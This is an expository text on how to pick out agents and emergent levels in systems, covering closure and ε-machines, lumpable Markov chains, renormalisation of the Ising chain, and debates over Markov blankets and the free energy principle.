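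A macro process has two machines of this sort. We build its ε-machine by grouping macro histories, and its *υ-machine* (upsilon-machine) by grouping micro histories only by what they imply about the macro level's future. The υ-machine therefore contains every micro difference that matters to the macro level, while the ε-machine contains only what we could work out from macro histories. Rosas and colleagues use the two machines to define three kinds of closure.

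| Kind of closure | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Informational | Once we know the macro history, the micro history adds no information about the macro future |
| Causal | The ε-machine and the υ-machine have the same causal states |
| Computational | Each causal state of the macro process is a group of causal states of the micro process |

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always coincide. This is a little surprising, because informational closure only compares two amounts of information, whereas causal closure requires two machines to match state by state. They also prove that either one implies computational closure if the coarse-graining is *spatial*, meaning the present micro state alone fixes the present macro state. The implication can fail if the coarse-graining involves time. For example, a macro level that repeats the micro state one step late can be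 informationally closed, but we can't work out its causal state from the micro level's present causal state.

Computational closure doesn't guarantee the other two kinds of closure. In one of their examples, states 1 and 3 lead at random to state 1 or 2, while states 2 and 4 lead at random to state 3 or 4. Suppose we group 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and start in each state with equal probability. The macro level then behaves like a fair coin. It has a single causal state, which we get trivially by merging all the micro causal states, so it is computationally closed. But anyone who knows the micro state can predict the next group with certainty.

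We can use causal closure to work out what interventions will do only if the micro description includes everything that affects the outcome. Otherwise, Rosas and colleagues say, we should read "causal" in Granger's sense, as a claim about prediction.

### Lumping the eight-state chain

Memoryless processes have an older and simpler test. Such a process is *lumpable* under a grouping if it stays memoryless after we group its states. It is *strongly* lumpable if this holds for every starting distribution, and *weakly* lumpable if it holds for at least one. To test for strong lumpability, we check that for any groups A and B, every state in A has the same total probability of moving to B.

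In the eight-state chain, each state in A (states 1 to 7) stays in A with probability 1. B (state 8) has only one member, so transition probabilities can't differ within it. The grouping into A and B is therefore strongly lumpable. The grouping into C (states 1 to 4) and D (states 5 to 8) is not, because states 5 to 7 often move to C and state 8 never does.

Rosas and colleagues prove that strong lumpability implies informational closure for chains that can eventually get from any state to any other and don't cycle with a fixed period. The eight-state chain doesn't meet the first condition, but we can check closure directly. If we know that the chain is in group A, learning its exact state, say state 3, doesn't improve our forecast of which group it will be in next.

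Lumpability also rules out the inaccurate grouping that effective information (EI) favoured in the altered chain, where state 7 sometimes moves to state 8. The grouping into A and B is not lumpable there, because state 7 can reach B in one step and states 1 to 6 can't. The exact three-state description is lumpable.

But the test is not very selective. Of the 4,140 ways to group the eight states of the original chain, 878 are lumpable: the 877 that keep state 8 apart, and the one that puts all eight states together. Informational closure is more lenient, because it lets us use the macro level's whole history. If we have ever seen the chain in C, we know it isn't in state 8, and if it has been in D for a very long time, it is almost certainly in state 8. With an unlimited record, all 4,140 groupings pass.

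### A gas in two chambers

One of Rosas and colleagues' case studies is the Ehrenfest model of a gas in a container with two connected chambers. At each step, we pick a molecule at random and, with probability q, move it to the other chamber. The micro state records the chamber of every molecule, and the macro state is the number of molecules in the left chamber.

With 40 molecules there are about 1.1 trillion micro states but only 41 macro states. If 30 molecules are on the left, that count falls by one with probability q × 30/40, whichever 30 they are. The count is therefore strongly lumpable, and Rosas and colleagues show that it is closed in all three senses. Simulating the count with only the 41 macro states gives exact probabilities, and setting the count gives as much control over later counts as arranging individual molecules would.

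They suggest that closed levels help explain how large organisms can act effectively. It is much easier to warm a glass of water than to redirect one of its molecules, and warming it is enough to control its later temperature. This gives an agent good reason to act on the closed levels of its surroundings, but it doesn't show that the agent is itself a closed level.

Another case study, closer to a brain, is a Hopfield network, which stores memories as patterns of active neurons and tends to settle into a stored pattern that resembles its starting state. Rosas and colleagues measure how similar the network's present activity is to each stored pattern. Each neuron's chance of being active at the next step depends only on these similarities. If the network stores five patterns, the five current similarities therefore predict the next five as accurately as the states of all the neurons do. Rosas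 and colleagues derived this result from the network's equations, but they acknowledge that ε-machines are hard to estimate from recordings of large systems.

### Levels that pass too easily

Suppose a system consists of a clock and a coin that someone tosses at every step. The coin's results are informationally closed, because nothing at any level predicts them. A constant is also closed, because its future is already certain. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a row of cells in which each cell turns on if either it or its neighbour, but not both, was on at the previous step. After the first step, the number of cells that are on is always even, so whether that number is odd or even is a closed level that never changes. If a system contains two identical clocks that always show the same time, they count as two emergent levels under closure.

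They fix this by comparing ε-machines instead of groupings. The coin and the constant both have a single causal state, so neither performs any computation in their sense. The two clocks have the same ε-machine, so they count as one.

The remedy works very well on the eight-state chain. With an unlimited record, every grouping except the one that puts all the states together has the same two causal states, "somewhere in 1 to 7" and "in 8". The 4,140 groupings therefore reduce to two machines, one of them trivial, whereas the hierarchy based on the CP score assigns a separate contribution to at least 877 of them. The full micro description also has these two causal states, so A and B are a shorter description of the same computation. This agrees with Aaronson's point that both levels carry 0.544 bits when their weights match.

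Hoel objects to closure because a valid description may contribute nothing causally. For the same reason, he doesn't treat his own accuracy check as enough for emergence. The example in *Causal Emergence 2.0* is the final form of the two-block system, in which each of the eight states leads only to itself. Grouping them into two blocks of four gives a perfectly closed level, but the CP score is already 1 for the eight states, so the blocks contribute nothing. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* similarly notes that merging every state into one passes any test of consistency.

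Hoel is right that closure doesn't measure how much a level contributes, but that amount depends on the measure we use. Rosas and colleagues divide up the information that the present carries about the future. The eight states carry 3 bits and the blocks carry 1 of them, so by this measure the blocks contribute a third. The CP score assigns them no contribution. Closure shows only whether we can ignore the micro details without making worse predictions, so we don't have to choose between these figures to use it.

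### A thermostat responds to its room

Agents raise a more serious problem because they have to respond to their surroundings. Many thermostats switch the heater on when the room is below, say, 19° and off when it is above 21°. Between those temperatures, they leave the heater as it is.

| Heater now | Next state if the room is below 19° | Next state if it is between 19° and 21° | Next state if it is above 21° |
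| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | On | Off | Off |
| On | On | On | Off |

Suppose that each of the three readings is equally likely at every step, whatever came before. If the heater is on now, it will be on at the next step with probability 2/3, so its history provides only 0.08 bits of information about its next state. Someone who can also see the room can predict that state exactly, so they have the full 1 bit.

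If our micro description includes the room, the heater's on–off level therefore falls 0.92 bits short of closure. If we leave the room out, the level is closed, but it describes only a switch that changes at random a third of the time. If the thermostat is broken and never turns the heater off, the level is closed whether or not we include the room.

Rosas and colleagues trace informational closure to earlier work that used it to measure how autonomous an organism is from its environment. An agent that was completely autonomous in this sense would be defective, because it couldn't adjust its actions to anything that happened around it.

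A better test is closure *given inputs*. Once we know the heater's present state and the temperature reading, the other details of the thermostat should add nothing:

I(thermostat's micro state now; heater's next state | heater's state now, reading now) = 0

The thermostat passes the closure test because, if the heater is off and the room is cold, the heater will come on whatever the exact voltages in the circuit. We have to coarse-grain the inputs as well as the device, since readings of 17.3° and 18.1° have the same effect.

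The 2024 theory does not represent such inputs separately. Rosas and colleagues treat an ε-machine as an automaton that changes state according to a string of symbols, but those symbols are the successive states of the process itself. Balduzzi (2011), in *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information*, allows for inputs from outside a chosen subsystem but averages over them as if they were noise. Averaging over the thermostat's inputs in this way would give us the random switch again.

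Allowing for inputs also helps when levels affect each other. In *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems*, Pessoa (2024) discusses Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse, in which the voltage across a cell's membrane opens and closes ion channels, and the channels in turn change the voltage. Pessoa concludes that neither level is privileged. A description of the voltage alone is not closed. But Hodgkin and Huxley's equations track both the voltage and the average state of the channels, and this mixed description is closed given the current entering the cell, so a closed level need not be one of the levels that textbooks use.

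To condition on inputs, we have to say in advance which variables are the inputs, and that choice already draws the system's border. Many other borders would pass the same test. For example, the room's temperature may be closed given the heater and the weather, and half of the thermostat's circuit may be closed given signals from the other half. We can use closure to check a proposed border and grain, but we need another reason to prefer that border.

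### Blocks of cells

Closure given inputs appears, though not under that name, in research on *cellular automata*, rows of cells that all follow the same rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is on or off, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all of them in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*.

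They grouped the cells into blocks of N, ran the rule for N steps, and looked for a way to sort the patterns within a block into a smaller set of coarse states. An attempt succeeded if running the automaton and then coarse-graining always gave the same result as coarse-graining first and then running a new rule on the blocks. Each block's next coarse state then depends only on its own coarse state and those of its two neighbours, so the block is closed given inputs from its neighbours.

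Even a block of four cells has 16 patterns, which we can sort into "on" and "off" in 65,534 non-trivial ways. Israeli and Goldenfeld found at least one coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. Their fuller paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, includes a traffic model in which each cell is a stretch of road and a car moves forward if the next cell is empty. If we take the cells in pairs and count the cars in each pair, we get an exact automaton with three states, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam.

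Rule 146 is a more striking example because its patterns look random. If we group its cells in threes and count a block as on only when all three cells are on, the blocks follow a very simple rule, in which a block stays on only if it and both its neighbours are on. Solid regions therefore shrink at a steady rate. Because this macro level is closed, replacing one partly filled block with another does not change the history of the blocks, even though it can change the later states of cells over an ever-wider area.

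A closed level can also be useless. Rule 110 can perform any computation a computer can, so there is no general shortcut for predicting it. But it never produces the pattern off-on-off-on-off. If we group its cells in fives and count a block as on only when it has this pattern, every block is off from the first step onwards, so the coarse-graining is exact but discards everything Rule 110 computes.

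Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that, as the scale increases, the probability of finding at least one coarse-graining approaches 1. If they are right, nearly every automaton has a closed coarse level, and having one is not evidence of an agent.

### Removing every second spin

Israeli and Goldenfeld describe their method as a form of *renormalisation*, in which physicists coarse-grain a system repeatedly, rescale it each time, and track how its laws change. The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising chain, a row of spins that each point up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to agree, and the *coupling* K sets how strongly. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(K × S), where S is the sum of the products of each pair of neighbouring spins.

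To coarse-grain the chain, we remove every second spin. Suppose s₂ lies between s₁ and s₃. We add up the probabilities for both values of s₂, which gives a factor of

exp(K(s₁ + s₃)) + exp(−K(s₁ + s₃))

This equals 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they disagree. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ would make agreement exp(2K′) times as likely as disagreement. The two ratios match if exp(2K′) = cosh 2K, which we can rewrite as

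tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

In a long chain, tanh K is the correlation between neighbouring spins, so the formula gives the correlation across two links as the product of the correlations across each. The remaining spins form another Ising chain with a weaker coupling, so we can repeat the step.

| Rounds of removal | Original distance between remaining neighbours | Correlation, tanh K | Coupling, K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
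| 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

After four rounds, the spins are almost independent. This eventually happens for any finite starting K, so a one-dimensional chain seen from far enough away always looks like a row of coin tosses.

Physicists call a quantity *irrelevant* if it shrinks under renormalisation and *relevant* if it grows. These labels apply near a *fixed point*, a set of laws that renormalisation leaves unchanged. At the fixed point K = 0 the spins are independent, and a small coupling is irrelevant because it shrinks in each round. At the opposite fixed point the coupling is so strong that all the spins point the same way. A weak magnetic field is relevant there because it doubles in each round, as each remaining spin takes on the field that acted on a removed neighbour. Most microscopic details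 are irrelevant, which is why materials made of very different atoms can behave alike at large scales.

### Coarse-graining a theory

We can find the law for the thinned chain by two routes. We can calculate its coupling, K′, from the original theory, K = 1, or we can record many arrangements of the original chain, discard every second spin, and fit K′ to the remaining data. Both routes give K′ = 0.66, so mathematicians would say that the diagram of these two routes *commutes*.

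Rosas and colleagues prove a similar result for causally closed levels under spatial coarse-graining, with the ε-machine as the theory. Building an ε-machine from the micro data and then coarse-graining it gives the same machine as coarse-graining the data first and building the machine from that.

Without closure, the macro theory can be more complicated than the micro one. One example from the literature is a process with three states, a, b and c, for which we supply the probabilities here. From a or b, the system moves to a, b or c with probability 1/3 each. From c, it stays in c with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to a. The micro process has only two causal states, since a and b give the same forecast.

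Now suppose we group b with c. When the system has just entered this group from a, its chance of returning to a at the next step is 22%. If it stays in the group for a second step, the chance falls to 15%, and after a third step to 12%, because the system is more and more likely to be in c. Every further step in the group changes this chance, so the macro process has infinitely many causal states, even though we removed a distinction from the description.

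### Variables that matter at a distance

Removing every second spin works neatly in one dimension because each spin has only two neighbours. On a square grid each spin has four, and removing one creates new interactions among all four of its neighbours. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, cite this as a simple case in which the choice of coarse variables makes the resulting laws unmanageable. Physicists usually rely on their understanding of a system to choose better variables.

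In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) replace this intuition with a calculation. For a small block of the system, they look for the coarse variable that has the most mutual information with the block's surroundings. They leave a buffer zone around the block so that purely local patterns don't count. In an Ising chain with K = 1, for example, a spin carries 0.083 bits of information about the spin four places away, while a coin tossed beside it carries none, so a method that can keep only one of the two should keep the spin.

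A neural network learned to do this from samples of a system, without being given the system's laws. For a two-dimensional Ising model, the network gave equal weight to all four spins in a 2 × 2 block, as physicists had done by hand. Repeating the procedure located, to within 1%, the temperature at which the system changes from disorder to order.

Their other, harder test used the dimer model, in which every point on a grid pairs up with exactly one neighbour. The useful large-scale variables in this model behave like electric fields and look nothing like the pairs. Physicists had already discovered this through separate mathematics, but the network found the variables from the samples alone. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of spins that tended to match but had no connection with anything else. These formed a conspicuous pattern, but the network's variables left them out. Similar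 networks trained in the standard way, to reproduce the data, picked out different features, so the variables that best summarise a block are not always the ones that matter far away from it.

Lenggenhager and colleagues explain why this choice also leads to simple laws. Suppose the coarse variable keeps all the information that a block has about its distant surroundings. In a one-dimensional system, the block separates the far left from the far right, so the two sides are independent once we know the block's coarse variable. The new laws therefore contain no direct interaction between them. A few coarse variables usually can't keep all the information, but Lenggenhager and colleagues found that in the Ising chain, long-range and complicated interactions become weaker as the coarse-graining keeps more of it.

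### A good variable need not have a goal

Renormalisation works best when a system is made of similar parts that interact mainly with their neighbours. We can then use the same rule for every block, and doubling the block size has a clear meaning. Lenggenhager and colleagues extend their results to chains whose couplings vary from place to place, so the parts need not be identical, but the method still needs some notion of distance.

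Many plausible agents lack this structure. Long fibres connect distant parts of a brain, and its regions do different jobs. In a firm, a manager in one city may direct staff in another, and it is unclear what a block twice as large would contain. Researchers have nonetheless applied renormalisation to trained neural networks and repeatedly coarse-grained Markov blankets, the sets of variables that separate a system's inside from its outside.

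Selecting variables by their information about distant surroundings also favours whatever a block has in common with those surroundings. If the block were an office, Koch-Janusz and Ringel's method would keep its temperature, which is highly informative about the temperature elsewhere in the building. The method would discard a plan that someone in the office has told nobody about, because the plan carries no information about the rest of the building, even though it may determine what that person does next.

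A closed variable may have no goal even if it seems to seek a target. In the gas with 40 molecules, the number of molecules on the left tends to fall when it is 30 and rise when it is 10. It returns towards 20 after any disturbance, much as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature. But every molecule moves at random, and the number tends to fall from 30 only because more molecules can leave the left chamber than can enter it.

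## Markov blankets as the border of an agent

One way to choose the inputs for a test of closure is to look for a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, when known, make the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. If a system has one, the blanket is a natural candidate for its border, because it contains all the information the inside has about the outside.

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets for diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Suppose a thermostat has a contact that sometimes sticks. The room's temperature sets the reading, the reading normally determines whether the contact closes, and the heater comes on if the contact is closed or someone has pressed an override button. In a diagram without loops, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The contact's blanket is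 therefore the reading, the heater and the button. Once we know all three, the room's temperature adds nothing to what we know about the contact. The button belongs in the blanket even though it doesn't affect the contact. If the heater is on and nobody pressed the button, the contact must be closed, but if somebody did press it, the contact may be open.

Every variable in such a diagram has a blanket, including the button. For Pearl, a variable's blanket is just the list of other variables worth consulting to infer its value.

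### From a blanket to beliefs

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses blankets to define physical things. He divides a system's variables, which he calls states, into *internal* states inside the thing, *external* states outside it, and a blanket between them. The blanket consists of *sensory* states, which internal states don't directly influence, and *active* states, which external states don't directly influence. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) uses a bacterium as an example. Its internal states are those of its interior, its sensory states are those of its surface, and its active states are those of the protein filaments beneath the surface. The blanket doesn't have to be a physical surface. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of vision, where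 the activity of the retina and the state of the eye muscles lie between the visual cortex and the object a person is looking at.

According to Friston's *free energy principle*, anything with such a blanket behaves as if it were inferring the state of its surroundings. If this is right, finding a blanket would give us both a border and something close to an agent.

The argument begins with a noisy system that has reached a steady state, in which the long-run probability p of each configuration stays constant. The *surprisal* of a configuration, −ln p, is high if the configuration is rare. Noise keeps knocking the system out of its usual configurations, so its own motion must keep returning it to them. Friston writes this motion as

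motion = (Q − Γ) ∇(−ln p)

where ∇(−ln p) is the direction in which surprisal rises most steeply and Γ is the strength of the noise. The part with Γ moves the system towards more probable configurations. The part with Q circulates among configurations that are equally probable, much as a planet circles the sun.

Now suppose the system has a blanket. For each blanket state b, there is an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. We can pair the two, and treat the average internal state as encoding a belief q about what is outside. The *variational free energy* measures how surprising the blanket state is and how wrong the belief is:

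F = −ln p(b) + D(q(external) ‖ p(external | b))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the formula for effective information. On average, the internal and active states change in ways that reduce surprisal, and therefore also reduce F if the beliefs are accurate. Changes in the internal states then look like perception, and changes in the active states look like attempts to avoid surprising sensations.

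Aguilera and colleagues list what this argument requires. The system must reach a steady state. Internal and external states must not influence each other directly, and they must be independent given the blanket. Circulating motion must not couple the internal, external, sensory and active states. Each average internal state must correspond to one average external state. The average motion must also describe the system's behaviour well.

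### Correlation without contact

Two things that never touch can still be dependent given whatever lies between them. Suppose b drifts back towards zero at unit rate while noise disturbs it. Outside it is s and inside it is z, and each moves towards the current value of b at unit rate, with its own independent noise. All three noises have a variance of 2 per unit of time. b looks like a perfect blanket because s and z never affect each other, but s and z are still dependent given the current value of b.

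In the steady state, b has a variance of 1, s and z each have a variance of 1.5, and every pair of variables has a covariance of 0.5. To find how s and z are related once we know b, we subtract the part that b accounts for:

remaining covariance of s and z = 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.25

remaining variance of each = 1.5 − 0.5² = 1.25

partial correlation = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2

So s and z are still correlated, and b is not a blanket at that instant. Both respond to b's past values, which we can't fully infer from its present value. If b is 1 now but was 3 a moment ago, s and z are both likely to be high. If we know the whole path of b up to the present, only the independent noises are left, so the correlation disappears.

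The size of the error depends on how fast b changes. If b changes ten times more slowly, with the same overall spread, its present value better predicts its recent past and the partial correlation falls to 0.08. It also falls to 0.08 if b changes ten times faster, because s and z then average out most of b's movements.

Pearl's rule for reading a Markov blanket off a diagram doesn't allow for loops. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, trace the intuition behind blankets to networks that have no loops and don't represent change over time.

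### What the critics proved

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found that work on the principle had used two definitions of a blanket as if they were the same. One requires that internal and external states have no direct influence on each other, and the other that they be independent given the blanket. Neither implies the other. In one counterexample, a system of four variables, the internal and external variables do not directly influence each other but have a partial correlation of about 0.15 given the sensory and active variables. In another, they do influence each other directly, but the strengths of the influences are balanced so that the two are independent given the blanket.

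In a later step of Friston's original 2013 argument, the internal states themselves encode beliefs. Biehl and colleagues also proved that suitable beliefs need not exist, and that when they do, they can be arbitrarily far from the correct distribution. Later versions instead use the average internal state for a given blanket state. But we can calculate that average from the blanket alone, so it is unclear why we should say that the internal states hold the belief.

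The inside can also be paired with the outside without a blanket, as Aguilera and colleagues point out for linear systems, in which every influence is proportional to its cause. In the example with s, b and z, the average values of s and z are both 1 when b is 2. We could therefore say that z, on average, encodes the best guess about s, even though b is not a blanket at that instant.

Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations were correct but that none undermined the principle. They agreed that the two definitions are independent and restricted the principle to systems that satisfy both, with no circulating motion between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other. They acknowledged that early formulations had not made this restriction explicit. They also argued that a large gap between the beliefs and the correct distribution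 is harmless as long as it stays roughly constant, because a constant doesn't change the direction in which free energy falls. Nothing guarantees that the gap stays constant. They said that the interpretation as inference holds only on average, as when neuroscientists average many responses to the same stimulus.

### How often the premises hold

Aguilera and colleagues then asked how many systems meet the conditions. They studied linear systems with weak influences between the parts, reasoning that an argument that fails for these is unlikely to succeed for more complicated ones. The systems had exact blankets only in a very narrow range of parameters. To remove the circulating motion between groups as well, the influences between them had to be symmetrical.

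If we halve the influence of b on s and z, the partial correlation is 0.06. If we then make the influence symmetric, so that s and z each influence b exactly as strongly as b influences them, the partial correlation is zero and b is an exact blanket. But agents and their surroundings rarely affect each other so evenly. For example, a thermostat's sensor responds to the temperature of the room but barely changes it. Aguilera and colleagues argue that such asymmetries are likely to be crucial to living things, which use them to exchange matter and energy with their surroundings and to keep their insides different from their outsides.

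Aguilera and colleagues' other main objection is that the average motion is often a poor guide to behaviour. When b is 2 in the original example, s is 1 on average and moves up towards b at an average rate of 1. But b is drifting down at an average rate of 2, and the average value of s for a given b is always half of b, so the most likely external state is falling at a rate of 1. The argument for inference treats these two rates as the same, but here they have opposite signs. Aguilera and colleagues say that if the principle describes only averages, it is like saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average. That may be true, but it is little help in predicting what one organism will do next.

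Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, answered by deriving exact conditions for a blanket. If no circulating motion couples the four groups, the absence of direct influence between inside and outside guarantees one. They expect blankets to be common in large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours, because most of the terms that could break the independence are then zero. They leave testing this in realistic models to later work.

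In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepts the critics' mathematics and grants that the principle reveals little about linear systems, "because linear systems are not interesting". He proposes stating the principle in terms of paths (whole histories of a system) instead of states at one instant. This resolves the example, because s and z are independent given the path of b.

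Defining blankets over paths also makes them much easier to find. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, note that a blanket of paths exists whenever inside and outside don't directly influence each other, provided that the noise in each is independent. Such a blanket accurately describes how a system is connected. But we can find one around any group of parts by including everything that directly interacts with the group, so its existence is not evidence that the group infers anything.

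### A border in the model or in the world

Even an exact blanket depends on which variables we include. Suppose we discover that power surges sometimes close the thermostat's contact and also make the lights flicker. Adding surges and lights to the diagram doesn't change the thermostat, but the old blanket no longer works, because the lights carry information about the contact that the reading, the heater and the button don't.

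*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers confuse two kinds of Markov blanket. A "Pearl blanket" is a tool for reasoning about a model, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. The paper makes a related distinction between inference *with* a model and inference *within* a model. An engineer can use a model to draw conclusions about a thermostat without supposing that the thermostat draws conclusions about the room. Only inference within a model could tell us where an agent ends, and the paper argues that this kind of inference needs philosophical premises that the mathematics can't supply.

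Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning but see a range of positions between these extremes. A researcher can start with a blanket as a tool and then make more specific claims about the world by adding details about the real boundary, such as how a cell builds and repairs its membrane. They also distinguish *being* a model of the environment from *having* one. To an observer, a steam engine's governor, whose spinning weights close a valve when the engine runs too fast, can be a model of the engine, but it doesn't have a model that it uses to make inferences. They suggest that attributing a model to a system is justified if it leads to new, testable predictions.

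That is a better standard than the presence of a blanket. But most of the evidence then comes from the membrane's chemistry or the successful prediction, and the blanket only indicates where to look for it.

Maxwell Ramstead, who has long defended the free energy principle, now takes a similarly modest view. He and the neuroscientist Jeff Beck write that a blanket indicates a possible way to divide a system into two interacting parts, "and nothing else". They think calling something an object is justified if the label makes observations easier to predict and compress, and that the label needs no deeper significance.

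### Finding blankets that move

Most work on the free energy principle assumes that researchers already know where the blanket is and that it always consists of the same parts. Critics offered flames as a counterexample because the matter in a flame constantly changes. Beck and Ramstead answer by letting the blanket move. As a flame burns along a fuse, they place the blanket at the current boundary between burned and unburned material.

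They also provide an algorithm for finding such blankets from data. It takes measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature, fuel and oxygen at each point along a fuse. It assumes that three small sets of hidden variables produce these measurements, one each for the environment, the blanket and the inside of the object. Each set can influence its own future. The blanket can also influence the other two sets and be influenced by them, but the environment and the inside can't influence each other directly.

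Each element also has a label at each moment, which assigns it to the environment, the blanket or the inside. Only the hidden variables in that set affect the element's measurements. Labels can change over time, but an element can't move from the environment to the inside without first belonging to the blanket. Each label can include several *roles*, so burned and unburned fuse can both count as environment even though they look very different.

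The algorithm fits the model by starting with a guess, then alternately estimating the labels from the current hidden variables and the hidden variables from the current labels. It updates the rules connecting them as it goes. Different starting guesses can lead to different answers, so Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system. They kept the run with the highest Bayesian score, which rises with closeness of fit to the data and falls with unnecessary complexity.

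They tried the algorithm on four simulated systems, including a burning fuse and Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball striking one end sends a ball swinging out from the other. A third was the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system in which a single moving point circles on one side for a while and then switches to the other.

| System | Object | Blanket | Environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
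| Newton's cradle, most common result | Moving balls | Balls that briefly gain speed in a collision | Balls hanging still |
| Newton's cradle, next most common result | Moving balls on one side | Balls hanging still | Moving balls on the other side |
| Burning fuse | Flame | Front and back of the burning zone | Burned and unburned fuse |
| Lorenz attractor | The point while it circles on the left | The point while it crosses over | The point while it circles on the right |

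The fourth system was a collection of simulated particles that attract and repel one another until they form something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects, and the algorithm used five: the initial disordered state, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane regularly changed from one object to another as the cell pulsed.

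Beck and Ramstead judged the labels by whether they made sense to a person looking at them. They report no accuracy figures and no comparison with independently assigned labels. The fuse gives the best support for their scoring method, because some runs labelled the burned section behind the flame as the object, and these scored lower than the runs that picked out the flame. Allowing labels to change also helped with Newton's cradle, where an earlier method with fixed blankets always found a single object centred on the middle ball.

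The other results are harder to interpret as borders. In the most common result for Newton's cradle, the blanket contains no balls most of the time. The Lorenz attractor contains only one moving point, so its "object" and "environment" are the same point at different times. Two of the cell's five objects are the same membrane before and after it changes shape. The algorithm seems to find parts and phases that behave differently, only some of which are separate things.

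Beck and Ramstead's method also has technical limits. It treats the hidden variables as linear and any departure from linearity as noise. In the version they tested, changes of label don't depend on what the blanket is doing, although they should under the general theory. Beck and Ramstead say they can't rely on the method for prediction. This weakens their case for now, since they justify labels partly by the labels' predictive value.

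### Blankets made of blankets

If a brain region has a blanket, a network of regions or the whole brain might have one too. Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues explored this in *Parcels and particles* (2021) by applying a form of renormalisation to brain scans. They estimate how strongly the activity of each small region influences the others. A group of strongly connected regions becomes the inside of a "particle", and the regions that link it to the rest become its blanket. They then summarise each particle by a few slowly changing patterns of activity in its blanket and discard the faster ones. These patterns become the parts of a new, coarser system, to which they apply the same procedure.

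Each round of coarse-graining produces fewer particles, which cover more of the brain and change more slowly. The result is a series of borders, each at its own grain, with no rule for deciding which one marks the agent. Beck and Ramstead also criticise the method because it looks for approximate blankets in a system's steady state, which are rare even when the system's inside and outside never interact directly.

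### Boundaries that preserve themselves

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch uses blankets in a different way, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He divides the world into an environment, the inside of a living system, an active boundary through which the inside affects the environment, and a passive boundary through which the environment affects the inside. He then measures how much information gets past the boundary. *Infiltration* is

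I(environment now; inside and active boundary next | inside and whole boundary now)

and *exfiltration* is the same quantity in the other direction. If both are zero, the boundary is perfect. Real boundaries leak, so he requires only that the two amounts be small.

Zero infiltration is closure given inputs, with the passive boundary as the input. Critch's measure avoids the problem with s, b and z because it measures dependence from one step to the next. Given the present values of b and z, the present value of s doesn't help predict the next value of z, so infiltration is zero even though s and z are correlated.

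Critch adds the condition that a living system must closely follow a *decision rule*, which takes the present state of the inside and the boundary and gives the next state of the inside and the active boundary. Following the rule must also preserve the system's boundary and its ability to keep following the rule. Unlike Friston, Critch thinks that organisms persist by continuing to function as decision-makers, and that many of them settle for good enough outcomes instead of minimising anything.

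The condition excludes a puff of smoke, which soon disperses, but it may not exclude a stone. A stone's surface separates its inside from the world, the stone's next state follows from its present one and what reaches the surface, and the stone lasts a very long time. Critch avoids the word "agent" because living systems are often not very agentic.

He wants to say what it would mean for an AI system to respect the boundaries of people, or of humanity as a whole. Crossing a boundary doesn't always violate it. For example, when two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, each follows its own decision rule. A later post, *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, suggests that an AI system might find the blankets it should respect by working out the causal structure of the world.

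The AI researcher Abram Demski doubted that Markov blankets could mark an agent's border. In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, the variables describe small regions of space and time. A blanket is a set of these variables, so it can't easily follow an animal that may move through any of the regions. Demski also argued against blankets in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), but withdrew his endorsement of that post after a reader's comment. Labels that change over time, like those in Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, are one way to follow something that moves.

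### Too many borders

Markov blankets are far too common to identify agents. In the chain of spins that physicists use to illustrate renormalisation, the blanket of any stretch is the pair of spins immediately before and after it. In a chain of 100 spins, 4,850 stretches have such a pair separating them from the rest of the chain. Beck and Ramstead make the same point about physical systems in general, where every small element has a blanket at every moment. Requiring the blanket to stay in one place doesn't help much, since any section of an unlit fuse would still qualify as an agent.

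Their solution is to prefer the blankets that give the simplest description of the whole system. This narrows the choice considerably, but more than one may remain. Newton's cradle can be divided in two ways that both seem natural, and which one scores better could depend on what we measure. A simple description also doesn't have to contain an agent. For example, the flame is the object in the simplest description that the algorithm found for the fuse.

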